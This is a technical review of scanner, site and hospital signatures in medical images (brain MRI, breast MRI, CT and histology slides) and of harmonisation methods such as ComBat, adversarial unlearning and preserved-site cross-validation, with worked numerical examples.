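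A classifier given only age and sex scored 37.9%, because some studies scanned children and others scanned elderly people. The rest of the gap could come from scanners or from other differences between the participants. Scanners do affect such measurements. Wachinger and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the measured volumes of one person's brain structures varied about ten times as much between scanners as between repeat scans on the same scanner.

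In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks to identify which of 41 sites each of 1,880 scans came from. About half of the scans were of people with Parkinson's disease. The network was 85% accurate on preprocessed scans, both before and after histogram matching, which adjusts each scan so that its mix of light and dark values resembles that of a reference scan.

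The researchers then removed all brightness information by giving a network only maps of how much each part of the brain had to expand or shrink to fit the template. The network still identified the site with 54% accuracy. When they shuffled the scans into ten artificial sites as a control, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance.

The network probably used information about the participants to achieve much of its 54% accuracy. It identified the site for 74% of healthy people but only 32% of those with Parkinson's, and for 60% of people over 60 but 36% of younger ones. Errors in fitting the brain to the template could also differ between scanners, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

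### Is a Parkinson's classifier secretly a site classifier?

In *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification*, the same group (Souza, Winder and colleagues) then examined a network trained to detect Parkinson's disease from those 1,880 scans. The network was 74% accurate. They replaced its last layer with a probe for sex, site or scanner model and kept the other layers unchanged. The probes identified the correct site, out of 41, for 71% of the scans and the correct scanner model, out of 19, for 79%.

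The probe for sex scored 75%, but guessing "man" for everyone in the test set would have scored 65%. The probe correctly identified 92% of the men and only 45% of the women.

Souza and colleagues also estimated how much of the link between a person's true diagnosis and the network's prediction ran through the probe's guess of the site. This indirect part was about as large as the direct part (1.50 compared with 1.49). For the scanner model, the indirect part was smaller than the direct part (0.73 compared with 2.00). They take this as evidence that the network used the site and scanner as shortcuts.

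The analysis does not prove that the network uses scanner traces in its diagnosis, because the probe's site prediction and the diagnosis come from the same internal features. Some sites had far more patients than others, and one had only healthy people. A network that detected only true signs of Parkinson's would therefore still give the probe some information about the site, and the site prediction and diagnosis would be linked even if the network used no scanner traces. However, a yes-or-no diagnosis alone would let the probe identify at most two sites, and it identified about 20. The network's features therefore contain more information about the site than the diagnosis alone provides, but how much this affects the diagnosis is uncertain.

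### How ComBat corrects measurements

The best-known harmonisation method for brain measurements is ComBat, which geneticists first used to correct for differences between batches of gene-activity data. It assumes that a site can affect a measurement in two ways, by shifting all the values up or down and by spreading them out or squeezing them together. For person j, scanned at site i, the model for measurement f is:

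Y_ijf = α_f + β_f·k_j + γ_if + δ_if × ε_ijf

- Y is the measured value, such as the volume of a brain structure.
- α is the baseline value across all sites.
- k lists the traits whose effects the researchers want to preserve, such as age and sex, and β is the size of those effects.
- γ is the additive site effect, the amount by which the site shifts the measurement.
- δ is the multiplicative site effect, the factor by which the site stretches people's deviations from the expected value.
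- ε is the person's own deviation, including random error.

After estimating these quantities, ComBat removes the two site effects and puts the rest back together:

harmonised value = (Y − α − β·k − γ) / δ + α + β·k

Estimates of γ and δ are unreliable when a site has scanned few people. ComBat therefore pulls the estimates for each measurement towards the values typical of that site's other measurements, as *Site effects how-to and when* explains.

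In an invented example, the average hippocampus has a volume of 4.0 ml at age 60 and shrinks by 0.02 ml a year. One site's scanner adds 0.3 ml to every measurement and multiplies each person's deviation from the expected volume for their age by 1.5. A 70-year-old scanned there has a measured hippocampal volume of 4.4 ml. The expected volume at that age is 3.8 ml, or 4.1 ml with the site's shift, so the measurement is 0.3 ml above expectation. Dividing by 1.5 gives a true deviation of 0.2 ml, and adding this to 3.8 ml gives a harmonised volume of 4.0 ml.

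Wachinger and colleagues tested several versions of ComBat on brain volumes alone, from which a random forest could identify the source study for 69% of scans. ComBat lowered the accuracy to 42% when it was not set to preserve any traits, but it also removed most of the relationship between brain volumes and age. A simpler method that gives every site the same average and spread had the same problem, because it makes children scanned at one site look like elderly people scanned at another.

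When ComBat preserved the effects of age and sex, the random forest identified 50% of the studies. An extended version of ComBat also removed the main pattern of variation shared by all the measurements. This reduced the figure to 45% and made the relationship with age stronger than in the original data.

These scores remain far above chance, but a correction that preserves the effect of age cannot lower them all the way to chance, because brain volumes vary with age and age helps identify the study. When Wachinger and colleagues predicted people's ages in a study left out of training, measurements harmonised with ComBat gave significantly smaller errors than the original ones.

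### When site and disease are linked

ComBat can remove signs of disease, just as it removed the effects of age. In another invented example, two sites scan equal numbers of people on identical machines. A disease shrinks the hippocampus from 4.0 to 3.5 ml. It affects 80% of the people at site A and 20% at site B, so the average volume is 3.6 ml at A and 3.9 ml at B.

A correction based only on site treats the gap between the two sites' averages as a scanner effect and moves both averages to 3.75 ml. Patients then measure 3.65 ml at A and 3.35 ml at B, while healthy people measure 4.15 ml and 3.85 ml. With both sites pooled, the difference between the patient and healthy averages falls from 0.5 to 0.32 ml. It would have disappeared if all the patients had come from A and all the healthy people from B.

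Researchers can add the diagnosis to the traits that ComBat preserves. This works in the 80% and 20% case because each site has both patients and healthy people to compare. It cannot work if each site has only one group, as in many of the COVID-19 datasets. It is also of little use for diagnosing a new patient, because the correction requires a diagnosis that is not yet known.

### Training a network to unlearn the scanner

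Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete (2021), in *Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal*, harmonised the internal features of a neural network instead of measurements. Their main example was a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan. They used a form of the adversarial training that Janizek and colleagues applied to chest X-rays, in which a classifier tries to predict the scanner from the network's features. They trained the network to make this classifier as uncertain as possible, rather than to make it fail.

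If p_n is the probability that the classifier gives to scanner n, and there are N scanners, this part of the training minimises the average of the following loss:

confusion loss = −(1/N) × (log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_N)

The confusion loss is lowest when every scanner gets the same probability. With three scanners, the loss is 1.10 if each gets one third and about 3.08 if one gets 98% and the others get 1% each.

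With two scanners, Dinsdale and colleagues also tried rewarding the network for the classifier's wrong guesses, and the classifier was then only 7.2% accurate. The network had not removed the scanner information, since reversing the classifier's guesses would have given the right scanner 92.8% of the time.

They tested their own method on UK Biobank and two other studies, OASIS and Whitehall II. The errors are average differences between predicted and true age, in years:

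| Training | UK Biobank | OASIS | Whitehall II | Scanner identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.24 | 4.19 | 2.89 | 96% |
| Ordinary, studies weighted equally | 3.55 | 3.90 | 2.62 | 98% |
| Unlearning, studies weighted equally | 3.38 | 3.90 | 2.56 | 34% |

Random guessing would identify the scanner 33% of the time. Unlearning did not harm age prediction, but most of the improvement on the two smaller studies came from weighting the studies equally. On 16 sites from ABIDE, a collection of autism studies, unlearning lowered accuracy at identifying the site from 55.9% to 6.4%, where chance was 6.25%.

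The evidence that unlearning helps on unfamiliar scanners is mixed. When each study was left out of training, unlearning reduced the reported error on its scans from 4.45 to 4.07 years for OASIS, from 4.71 to 4.60 for Whitehall II and from 5.71 to 3.38 for UK Biobank. The large improvement for UK Biobank is hard to reconcile with the error of 4.11 years that the same method gave after training on 452 scans from each of the three studies, including UK Biobank.

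Unlearning has the same difficulty as ComBat when the site is linked to what the network should predict. If two sites have equal numbers of people, and 80% have a disease at one site but 20% at the other, a perfect diagnosis alone is enough to identify a person's site 80% of the time. Features that allow the site to be identified only 50% of the time therefore cannot contain a perfect diagnosis.

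Dinsdale and colleagues propose unlearning the scanner only on people who are comparable across sites. They selected scans from UK Biobank and OASIS so that the two groups' ages overlapped by only five years, then tested age prediction on people of all ages. Ordinary training gave errors of 16.5 and 15.5 years. Unlearning on everyone reduced these to 6.1 and 4.4 years, and unlearning only on people in the overlapping age range gave 5.5 and 4.4. To predict a disease, researchers could unlearn the scanner on healthy people alone, provided that every site had scanned some. Without overlapping groups or such scans, Dinsdale and colleagues expect unlearning to remove useful information too.

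### When a site classifier fails

Dinsdale and colleagues measured the remaining scanner information with the classifier they had used during unlearning, after training it further on the final features. Unlearning had trained the features to confuse that classifier, so a different kind of classifier might have detected scanner information that it missed.

Researchers who harmonise whole images often use an even weaker test, in which they train a site classifier on the original scans, apply it unchanged to the harmonised ones and take a drop in accuracy as evidence that the site information has gone. *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score* (Islam, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) examined this practice using seven harmonisation methods on 1,112 ABIDE scans from 17 sites. Blurring the scans reduced the original classifier's accuracy to chance, even though it made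 their brightness less like that of the site they were supposed to match.

A classifier trained to identify the site from unharmonised images was 25% accurate on images harmonised with HACA3, a deep-learning method. A new classifier trained on the harmonised images was 75% accurate, and another was 71% accurate using only brightness histograms, which give the number of points at each brightness level but not their locations. The harmonised images still contained plenty of site information, and the old classifier failed because they differed from the images it was trained on.

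Training a new classifier is a much better test, but if it fails, that shows only that this type of classifier could not identify the site from this amount of data. For instance, ComBat corrects the average and spread of each measurement separately, so a classifier that uses several measurements together may still detect differences between sites in how those measurements vary with one another.

Low site-classification accuracy also does not show whether harmonisation preserved biological information, as the survey *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2025) points out. *Unified Multi-Site Multi-Sequence Brain MRI Harmonization Enriched by Biomedical Semantic Style* (2026) compared methods on data from 58 sites. One method reduced site-classification accuracy to 16.6% but gave worse age predictions than the paper's proposed method.

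It can be hard to tell whether harmonisation has removed signs of disease. *Evaluation of neuroCombat and Deep Learning Harmonization for Multi-Site Magnetic Resonance Neuroimaging* compared two methods, HACA3 and ComBat, on scans of young people, some of whom had been exposed to alcohol before birth. HACA3 made scans from different sites look more alike, but the seven brain regions that had differed significantly between sites still did. ComBat removed the significant site differences in all seven. In the original data, one frontal region was significantly smaller in the alcohol-exposed group (p = 0.034). After HACA3, this difference was no longer significant (p = 0.17), but its estimated size had shrunk by only 8%. The loss of significance may therefore be due more to noisier measurements than to HACA3 removing an effect of alcohol.

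### Scanning the same people at several sites

The most direct way to separate differences between scanners from differences between patients is to scan the same people at every site. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites* (2019), Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues scanned nine healthy men at 12 sites in Japan, in 411 sessions. They combined these scans with data from 805 other people, some healthy and some with psychiatric disorders, at nine of the sites.

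The scans were functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen while a person lies at rest. From each scan, the researchers calculated 35,778 "connections", which measure how closely activity in two brain regions rises and falls together. They modelled each connection as a sum:

connection = overall average + measurement bias + sampling bias + disorder + individual + noise

In ordinary pooled data, differences between sites mix measurement bias, which comes from a site's machine and settings, with sampling bias, which comes from the kind of people the site recruits. The same nine travellers were scanned at every site, so consistent differences between their scans at different sites had to come from measurement. The researchers then fitted both datasets together and estimated sampling bias from the differences that remained in the larger group.

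They summarised the size of each effect by its standard deviation across all the connections:

| Source of variation | Typical size |
|---|---|
| Individual differences | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Depression | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, healthy people | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, depression | 0.021 |

The scanners and their settings affected the connections slightly more than any of the disorders did. The autism estimate is less certain than the others because all the patients with autism came from one site, so the figure includes that site's sampling bias. Among the scanner factors, phase-encoding direction had the largest effect, followed by manufacturer.

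Yamashita and colleagues then subtracted only the measurement bias. When they estimated the correction on half of the data and tested it on the other half, measurement bias fell by 29%, compared with 3% for ComBat. The test favoured their method, because the same nine men appeared in both halves and ComBat did not use the travellers' scans.

The advantage was also less clear in predictions for new datasets. ComBat gave the best results for depression and age, but did worse than no harmonisation for schizophrenia. The travelling-subject correction improved predictions of all three.

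ComBat also did well in a later study, *Brain structure characteristics in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder elucidated using traveling-subject harmonization*. In 14 people scanned on four machines, measurements of 40 of 82 brain regions differed significantly between machines. The travelling-subject correction and ComBat each removed these differences and raised the agreement between repeated measurements from 0.60 to 0.68, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

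Travelling subjects are expensive, and researchers cannot scan them on machines that hospitals have already replaced. They are also usually healthy. Data from nine men in their twenties and early thirties cannot show whether two machines image an elderly or diseased brain differently.

*Superpixel-ComBat multi-site harmonization of unpaired T1W MRI data in Huntington's disease* describes a cheaper alternative to scanning the same people at every site, tested on 538 people and six scanners. It pairs healthy people from different sites who have similar demographics and treats each pair as if they were one person scanned at both sites. The correction can therefore remove real anatomical differences between the two people, because it treats them as differences between the scanners.

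## Predicting protocol settings from breast MRI and CT

A scanner's signature combines the effects of many settings, such as the phase-encoding direction in the Japanese travelling-subject study. A network may therefore be able to recover individual settings from an image, as well as the site. In *Reverse Engineering Breast MRIs*, Konz and Mazurowski (2023) tried to recover 12 settings at once.

### Twelve settings from one slice

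The scans came from 922 breast cancer patients at Duke University in North Carolina. After excluding five patients with missing records, Konz and Mazurowski drew 14,000 single slices at random, about 15 per patient. They trained a standard network, ResNet-18, on 9,952 slices and tested it on 1,984 slices from other patients. For ten settings, the network predicted a category from a list. "Right in two guesses" below means the correct category was among the network's two most probable answers.

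| Setting | Categories | Right | Right in two guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer (GE or Siemens) | 2 | 99.7% | – |
| Flip angle (how far each radio pulse tips the tissue's magnetisation) | 4 | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Scan options, such as fat suppression | 9 | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Magnet strength | 5 | 98.2% | 99.7% |
| Scanner model | 8 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| Patient position (head or feet first) | 2 | 97.7% | – |
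| Acquisition matrix (number of points measured) | 10 | 91.5% | 99.1% |
| Injected contrast agent | 6 | 84.7% | 95.5% |
| Slice thickness | 21 | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Field of view (width of the area imaged) | 27 | 51.2% | 69.3% |

Field of view and slice thickness are continuous quantities divided into many categories, so predicting a neighboring category counts as an error. Konz and Mazurowski also trained networks to predict both settings as numbers. The typical error was only about 4% for field of view, but it was 0.4 mm for slice thickness, which is large when slices may be 1.3 or 2 mm thick.

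The network also predicted echo time and repetition time, both in milliseconds (ms). Echo times ranged from 1.25 to 2.76 ms, and the mean squared error of 0.0116 corresponds to a typical error of 0.11 ms, or 4% to 9% of the true value. Repetition times ranged from 3.54 to 7.40 ms, with a typical error of 0.17 ms, or 2% to 5%. Konz and Mazurowski put the average errors below 1%, but they seem to have treated the squared error as the error itself.

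### How the two times change tissue contrast

An MRI scanner sends radio pulses into the body and records the signal that comes back. The repetition time (TR) is the interval between pulses, and the echo time (TE) is the delay between a pulse and the recording. Between pulses, the tissue's magnetisation recovers at a rate described by a time called T1. After each pulse, the signal fades at a rate described by another time, T2*. Both differ between tissues. For the fast scans usual in contrast-enhanced breast MRI, with a flip angle α, the signal is approximately proportional to:

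sin α × (1 − E) / (1 − E × cos α) × e^(−TE/T2*), where E = e^(−TR/T1)

A short repetition time makes tissue that recovers slowly look dark. For example, a tumour that has taken up contrast agent might have a T1 of 400 ms, and the tissue around it a T1 of 1,400 ms. If the two are otherwise alike and the flip angle is 10°, the tumour is 2.5 times as bright as the surrounding tissue at a repetition time of 4 ms and 2.2 times as bright at 7 ms.

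A long echo time darkens tissue whose signal fades quickly, but this effect is small over the range of echo times in the Duke scans. Tissue with a T2* of 20 ms would be 4% darker than otherwise identical tissue with a T2* of 60 ms at the shortest echo time, and 9% darker at the longest. Echo time also determines whether the signals from fat and water add up or cancel out, but these scans suppressed most of the fat signal.

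A network given only the image has no separate measurement of the tissue's T1 or T2*. The same contrast could come from a different setting or a different breast, so the network probably did not infer the echo time from contrast alone.

### Settings that occur together

The network could have used the manufacturer instead. In the training images, the correlation between manufacturer and each of the two times was about 0.82 in magnitude, and the correlation between the two times was 0.85. If every GE scan had used one echo time and every Siemens scan another, it would be impossible to tell from the network's accuracy whether it had detected the manufacturer or the echo time. The COVID-19 datasets have the same problem.

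Konz and Mazurowski reply that their network did much better than these correlations would allow. They point to the contrast agent, which correlated only weakly with most other settings. But they calculated the correlations from code numbers assigned to the categories, and a correlation calculated this way can be weak even when two settings are strongly related. If one scanner used agents 1 and 3 equally often and another used only agent 2, the correlation between scanner and agent would be zero, although the agent would reveal the scanner.

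They also found that 71 of the 114 combinations of settings in the test images did not occur in the training images. However, the test set contained only about 130 patients, so nearly every patient had a unique combination. A small change in the field of view is enough to make a combination new, even if the scanner and all the other settings occur in the training images.

### Kernel, dose and noise texture in CT

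When a computer reconstructs a CT slice, it applies a filter called the *reconstruction kernel*. A sharp kernel amplifies fine detail, which makes edges crisper but noise stronger and finer-grained. A smooth kernel softens edges and reduces noise.

A higher dose also reduces noise, roughly in proportion to the square root of the dose. In *Influence of Sinogram Affirmed Iterative Reconstruction of CT Data on Image Noise*, an eightfold increase in exposure with one kernel cut the noise from 10.4 to 3.8 Hounsfield units (the CT brightness scale), close to the expected 2.8-fold reduction. But a noise-reducing reconstruction method brought it down to 4.7 units at the lowest exposure, so the dose cannot be inferred from the amount of noise alone.

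Noise texture provides more information, and physicists describe it with the *noise power spectrum*. They scan a uniform object, such as a tank of water, and subtract the average brightness so that only noise remains. They then split the noise into waves, from broad blotches to fine grain, and measure the strength of each. *A comprehensive assessment of physical image quality of five different scanners* gives the formula:

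NPS(fx, fy) = (Δx × Δy) / (Nx × Ny) × average of |FFT(noise)|²

fx and fy are the number of waves per millimetre in each direction, Δx and Δy are the width and height of a pixel, and Nx and Ny are the number of pixels in each direction. FFT is the Fourier transform, which splits the noise into waves, and the average is over several patches of the image. *New adaptive statistical iterative reconstruction ASiR‐V* explains that the area under the spectrum is the variance of the noise. The spectrum's shape describes the texture.

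*Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT* (Viry, Monnin and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on one GE scanner. Without noise reduction, the average noise frequency was about 0.48 waves per millimetre with the "Lung" kernel and 0.68 with "Bone+". Changing the dose by up to ninefold moved these averages by less than 0.01. Strong noise reduction lowered the "Lung" average to about 0.39, so texture depends on the reconstruction method as well as the kernel.

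Some kernels also reveal the manufacturer. *Quantitative comparison of noise texture across CT scanners from different manufacturers* (2012) compared a GE and a Siemens scanner using the same test object. GE's "Standard" kernel produced almost the same texture as Siemens's B43f, but "Bone", "Bone+" and "Edge" had no close Siemens equivalent. A classifier might therefore recognise a GE scanner by its bone kernel but fail when the hospital uses "Standard".

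### From camera fingerprints to CT scanners

Attempts to identify CT scanners from noise began with the method of recognising a camera by its sensor's fixed noise pattern. Lukás, Fridrich and Goljan (2006), in *Digital camera identification from sensor pattern noise*, did this in three steps:

1. Remove the noise from a photograph with a filter, and subtract the result from the original. What remains is mostly noise.
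2. Average these remainders over many photographs from the same camera. Random noise cancels out, while the fixed pattern stays.
3. Calculate the correlation between this average and the remainder from a new photograph. A high correlation indicates the same camera.

The method relies on each sensor element affecting the same place in every picture, but in CT the detector rotates around the patient and each pixel combines measurements from many detector elements. A faulty element tends to leave a ring instead of a dot, and manufacturers' software is designed to remove these rings. The reconstruction kernel changes the remaining noise, and changing the field of view moves it to other pixels.

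In *Improving Sensor Noise Analysis for CT-Scanner Identification* (2015), Kharboutly, Puech and colleagues nevertheless got good results by also masking out the edges of objects. They scanned test objects on two Siemens machines and one GE machine, and built each machine's fingerprint from 200 slices. The method correctly identified 94.3% and 95.2% of the remaining slices from the two Siemens machines and all of those from the GE machine. But they chose the 200 slices at random, so the fingerprint and test slices could come from the same scan.

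Gerlofsma, Petkovic and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Neural Nets on Sensor Noise to Identify CT Scanner Manufacturers*, showed how much this matters. They used 1,018 public lung scans from 15 scanner models and four manufacturers, with 6,000 slices per manufacturer. When they put slices from the same scan in both the training and test sets, a small network identified the manufacturer 99.8% of the time. When they kept each scan's slices together, accuracy was lower:

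| Method | Unprocessed slices | Extracted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with an average pattern | 66.8% | 66.4% |
| Neural network | 92.5% | 93.6% |

Chance accuracy was 25%. The network more likely recognised manufacturers by their reconstruction software, or by the settings hospitals used with each brand, than by detector flaws, which differ even between machines from the same manufacturer. Gerlofsma and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that distinguished three manufacturers with 91.1% accuracy using only the distribution of CT values, which contains no spatial pattern.

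The collection had only 75 Philips and 70 Toshiba scans, so a few scans could change the results considerably. The network identified 73% of Philips slices before noise extraction and 99% after it, while the Siemens figure fell from 99% to 78%.

*Computed tomography image origin identification based on original sensor pattern noise* describes features that capture traces of reconstruction directly, with one set for the detector's noise and another for how each manufacturer's secret algorithm alters it. In *Measuring computed tomography scanner variability of radiomics features*, texture measurements from 17 scans of the same test object grouped partly by manufacturer, so differences between patients cannot be the only clue to the manufacturer.

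### Repairing records and choosing models

Scan files normally record the machine and settings, but the entries can be missing or wrong. In *Extending TotalSegmentator*, Wasserthal, Cyriac and colleagues (2026) trained a free tool to fill such gaps on 57,291 CT examinations from the University Hospital Basel. On another 501 examinations from the hospital, it identified the manufacturer 98.8% of the time. Its average error for tube voltage was 5.6 kilovolts, which is usually small enough to identify the right setting when the choices are 20 kilovolts apart.

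The average error for tube current was 166 milliamperes, which is large given that Viry and colleagues' currents ranged from 10 to 575. Body size, slice thickness and kernel also affect noise, so many different currents could produce the same image. The tool also shrinks scans to a grid with 2 mm spacing, which cannot represent more than 0.25 waves per millimetre. The noise frequencies that distinguished the kernels in Viry and colleagues' measurements were well above that limit, so the tool must identify manufacturers mostly by other clues. Wasserthal and colleagues tested predictions of patient traits such as age and weight on outside scans, but not predictions of scanner settings. The tool may have learned to recognise Basel's machines rather than manufacturers in general.

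Even an accurate tool should not overwrite records automatically. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scan records list the wrong manufacturer, and a tool identifies the manufacturer correctly 98.8% of the time. It will flag about 99 of the wrong records but also about 119 correct ones, so fewer than half of the flagged records are wrong. The tool can still save work, because staff need to check only about 218 records instead of 10,000.

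A similar tool can check whether a hospital followed a protocol. *Convolutional neural networks for automatic image quality control and EARL compliance* describes a network that distinguished PET scans (which map a radioactive tracer) reconstructed to a European standard from those reconstructed with ordinary clinical settings. The network made no errors in cross-validation. A second network, which distinguished two versions of the standard, made most of its mistakes on scans of patients with small tumours, so a patient's disease can affect how well a network recognises a setting.

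Recovered settings can also help staff choose a suitable diagnostic model. Konz and Mazurowski trained one network on GE images and another on Siemens images to find slices with cancer. On all the test images, the networks were 68.8% and 56.5% accurate, respectively. Choosing between them by the predicted manufacturer raised accuracy to 77.0%, almost as good as using the true manufacturer (77.4%). These figures imply that the networks were right slightly less than half the time on images from the other manufacturer. Konz and Mazurowski did not compare this approach with the obvious alternative, a single network trained on both manufacturers' images.

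### Separating a setting from its usual machine

A hospital might, for example, use a sharp kernel for 90% of scans on machine A and a smooth one for 90% of scans on machine B. A network that recognises only the machine would predict the kernel correctly 90% of the time, but would be wrong on every exception, such as a smooth scan from A. Researchers can detect this by testing the network on the exceptions, or by measuring its accuracy within each machine on equal numbers of sharp and smooth scans, where it would score 50%.

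This still leaves differences between patients, since staff may choose a sharp kernel when they want to examine bone. CT offers a better test, because the same raw measurements can be reconstructed with different kernels without another scan. *A BEMD-Based Quaternion Filtering Approach Sharp-to-Soft Kernel CT Image Conversion* (2026) uses data of this kind, with 611 chest slices from one Siemens scanner and eight kernels. Researchers could give such images to a network already trained on ordinary hospital scans. If its prediction changes with the kernel while the patient, machine and dose stay the same, the network has detected an effect of the kernel.

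To isolate the effect of echo time, researchers would have to scan the same person again on the same machine, changing only that setting. This means keeping the repetition time constant, although scanner software often adjusts the two together.

A network that predicts a setting correctly on one scanner may not do so on another, because a setting with the same name can have different effects. *Technical note scanner dependence of adaptive statistical* reports that one manufacturer's noise reduction worked within single slices on one scanner and across neighbouring slices on another, and that this affected texture differently. A network trained to predict the setting's name may therefore also need to recognise the scanner. Training it to predict a measured property instead, such as the average noise frequency, would avoid this problem.

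## Identifying the submitting hospital from tissue slides

The texture of a CT image comes from a machine and its software. The look of a tissue slide also depends on the laboratory staff who prepare it by hand and the chemicals they use. Several steps can differ between hospitals:

1. Staff preserve the tissue, either by soaking it in formalin and embedding it in wax or by freezing it. Each method distorts the tissue in its own way.
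2. They cut a slice a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Thicker slices take up more dye and look darker.
3. They stain the slice with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most other tissue pink. The exact shades depend on the recipe and on how long the slice stays in each dye.
4. A scanner photographs the slide, with its own colour calibration, sharpness and resolution.
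5. Software compresses the very large file, often as a JPEG.

### Hospitals in The Cancer Genome Atlas

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, looked for hospital signatures in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides that many researchers use both to train and to test their networks. They studied more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. A pathologist outlined the tumour on each slide, which excluded pen marks and other clues outside it. The researchers then cut the tumour into tiles about 0.3 mm wide and trained a network to identify the hospital, one cancer type at a time.

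The average AUC for identifying a hospital ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for clear cell kidney cancer. A network given only clinical facts, such as age and tumour stage, averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between the patients explain little of this performance. The hospitals' own scanners probably don't explain much either, because TCGA digitised its slides centrally, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). The most likely remaining explanation is how the tissue was prepared. Howard and colleagues mapped how their network arranged the breast cancer slides and saw a gradient from mostly purple to mostly pink.

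They also ran a simulation to compare the effects of staining and biology. They trained a network to pick out 23 of 69 breast cancer patients from a single hospital. They varied how many of the 23 had tumours without oestrogen receptors, a difference that networks can detect in the tissue, and how many had slides with slightly altered colours. When all 23 had altered colours, the network picked them out perfectly, regardless of how many had tumours without the receptors. The researchers conclude that staining matters more than biology, but the result depends on how large they made the colour change, and a real hospital's signature is unlikely to be so uniform.

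*Biased data, biased AI* reports lower accuracy on a harder task, identifying which of more than 140 hospitals supplied a TCGA slide. Accuracy was 70% using features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and 86% using features from a network of the same design trained to recognise cancer types in TCGA. The 86% is hard to interpret because hospitals contributed different cancers, so recognising the cancer narrows down the hospital. Howard and colleagues avoided this problem by studying each cancer separately.

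### What colour correction changed

The usual remedy is *stain normalisation*, which adjusts every slide's colours to match a reference. Reinhard's method matches the average and spread of the colours, while Macenko's estimates the shades of the two dyes and replaces them with standard ones. *Colour augmentation* instead changes the colours at random during training, so the network learns not to rely on them.

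Howard and colleagues tried both of these normalisation methods, two kinds of greyscale and two strengths of augmentation. The AUC for identifying the hospital stayed above 0.85 with every normalisation method and every cancer. Greyscale lowered the AUC most, but it also discards colours that a diagnosis may need.

Texture helps explain why the hospital remained identifiable. The researchers measured how often particular shades occur next to each other, which captures how coarse or smooth an image is. These measurements differed between hospitals more than average colour did, and normalisation hardly changed them. Forcing textures to match across hospitals would be risky, because a tumour's texture is also a sign of how it behaves.

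### Keeping each hospital in one fold

Researchers often test a network by *cross-validation*. They divide the patients into groups called folds, train on all but one fold, test on the one left out, and repeat until every fold has been tested. If each fold contains patients from every hospital, a network can learn a hospital's mutation rate during training and use it on the test patients.

*Preserved-site cross-validation* prevents this by putting all of a hospital's patients in the same fold. Assigning hospitals at random could leave one fold with most of the mutations, so Howard and colleagues used an optimisation program to find the assignment that minimises:

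error = Σ_f Σ_c (Σ_s m_sc × n_sf − Σ_s n_sf / k)²

Here n_sf is the number of patients at hospital s with outcome f (such as "mutation" or "no mutation"), and k is the number of folds. The variable m_sc is 1 if hospital s is in fold c and 0 otherwise. Each hospital must be in exactly one fold. The formula compares the number of patients with each outcome in each fold with an equal share, then adds up the squared differences.

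In an invented example, six hospitals supply 180 patients, 60 of them with a mutation. Three equal folds would each have 20 patients with the mutation and 40 without. This assignment achieves that, so its error is 0:

| Fold | Hospitals (patients with the mutation) | With mutation | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (18 of 30), B (2 of 30) | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | C (12 of 30), D (8 of 30) | 20 | 40 |
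| 3 | E (15 of 40), F (5 of 20) | 20 | 40 |

Swapping B and C would put 30 mutations in the first fold and 10 in the second, for an error of 400.

Suppose a network recognises only the hospital and scores each patient by that hospital's mutation rate. If every fold contained the same mix of hospitals, its AUC would be 0.70. The folds in the table keep the test hospitals out of training, so the network cannot learn their mutation rates. If it gave all their patients the same score, its AUC would be 0.5.

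### Survival, mutations and ancestry

Howard and colleagues compared the two kinds of cross-validation on 58 combinations of cancer and outcome. The program balanced the folds perfectly for 32 of them. The folds were badly unbalanced for only seven, all in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals had contributed.

Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUC by 0.069 on average. Of the 56 outcomes that the networks could predict under ordinary cross-validation, 51 had lower scores and 20 were no longer significantly better than chance. These are some of the AUCs:

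| Outcome | Cancer | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry | Lung (squamous) | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| Genetic ancestry | Colorectal | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Three years without progression | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Three years without progression | Head and neck | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
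| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| PIK3R1 mutation | Lung (squamous) | 0.614 | 0.386 |
| Mucus-producing type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Losing a shortcut may not explain all of these drops. Acquisition shift alone could lower a score, and the method can also hide a true biological link that exists at only one hospital. A network that only lost its shortcut should have an AUC of about 0.5, so an AUC as low as 0.386 needs some further explanation. The researchers note that some of the mutations were rare, which makes their scores more subject to chance.

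Still, acquisition shift should affect every outcome to some extent, but performance barely changed for outcomes with a clear basis in the tissue. These included tumour grade in kidney and head and neck cancer, the two main types of breast cancer, and oestrogen receptor status. Several mutations also remained predictable, including TP53 in breast cancer. Performance fell most for outcomes such as ancestry, which differs greatly between hospitals because they serve different communities. An unfamiliar stain may also obscure fainter signs in the tissue more easily, so the pattern supports the shortcut explanation without proving it.

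A more direct test used slides from the University of Chicago, the only hospital where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. If a network had linked Chicago's slides with African ancestry, it should have misclassified the hospital's European-ancestry patients. Such errors were significantly more common when the network had trained on slides from other Chicago patients. This is weak evidence, because only three of the 20 Chicago patients had European ancestry and the significance test treated 2,206 tiles from the 20 patients as independent.

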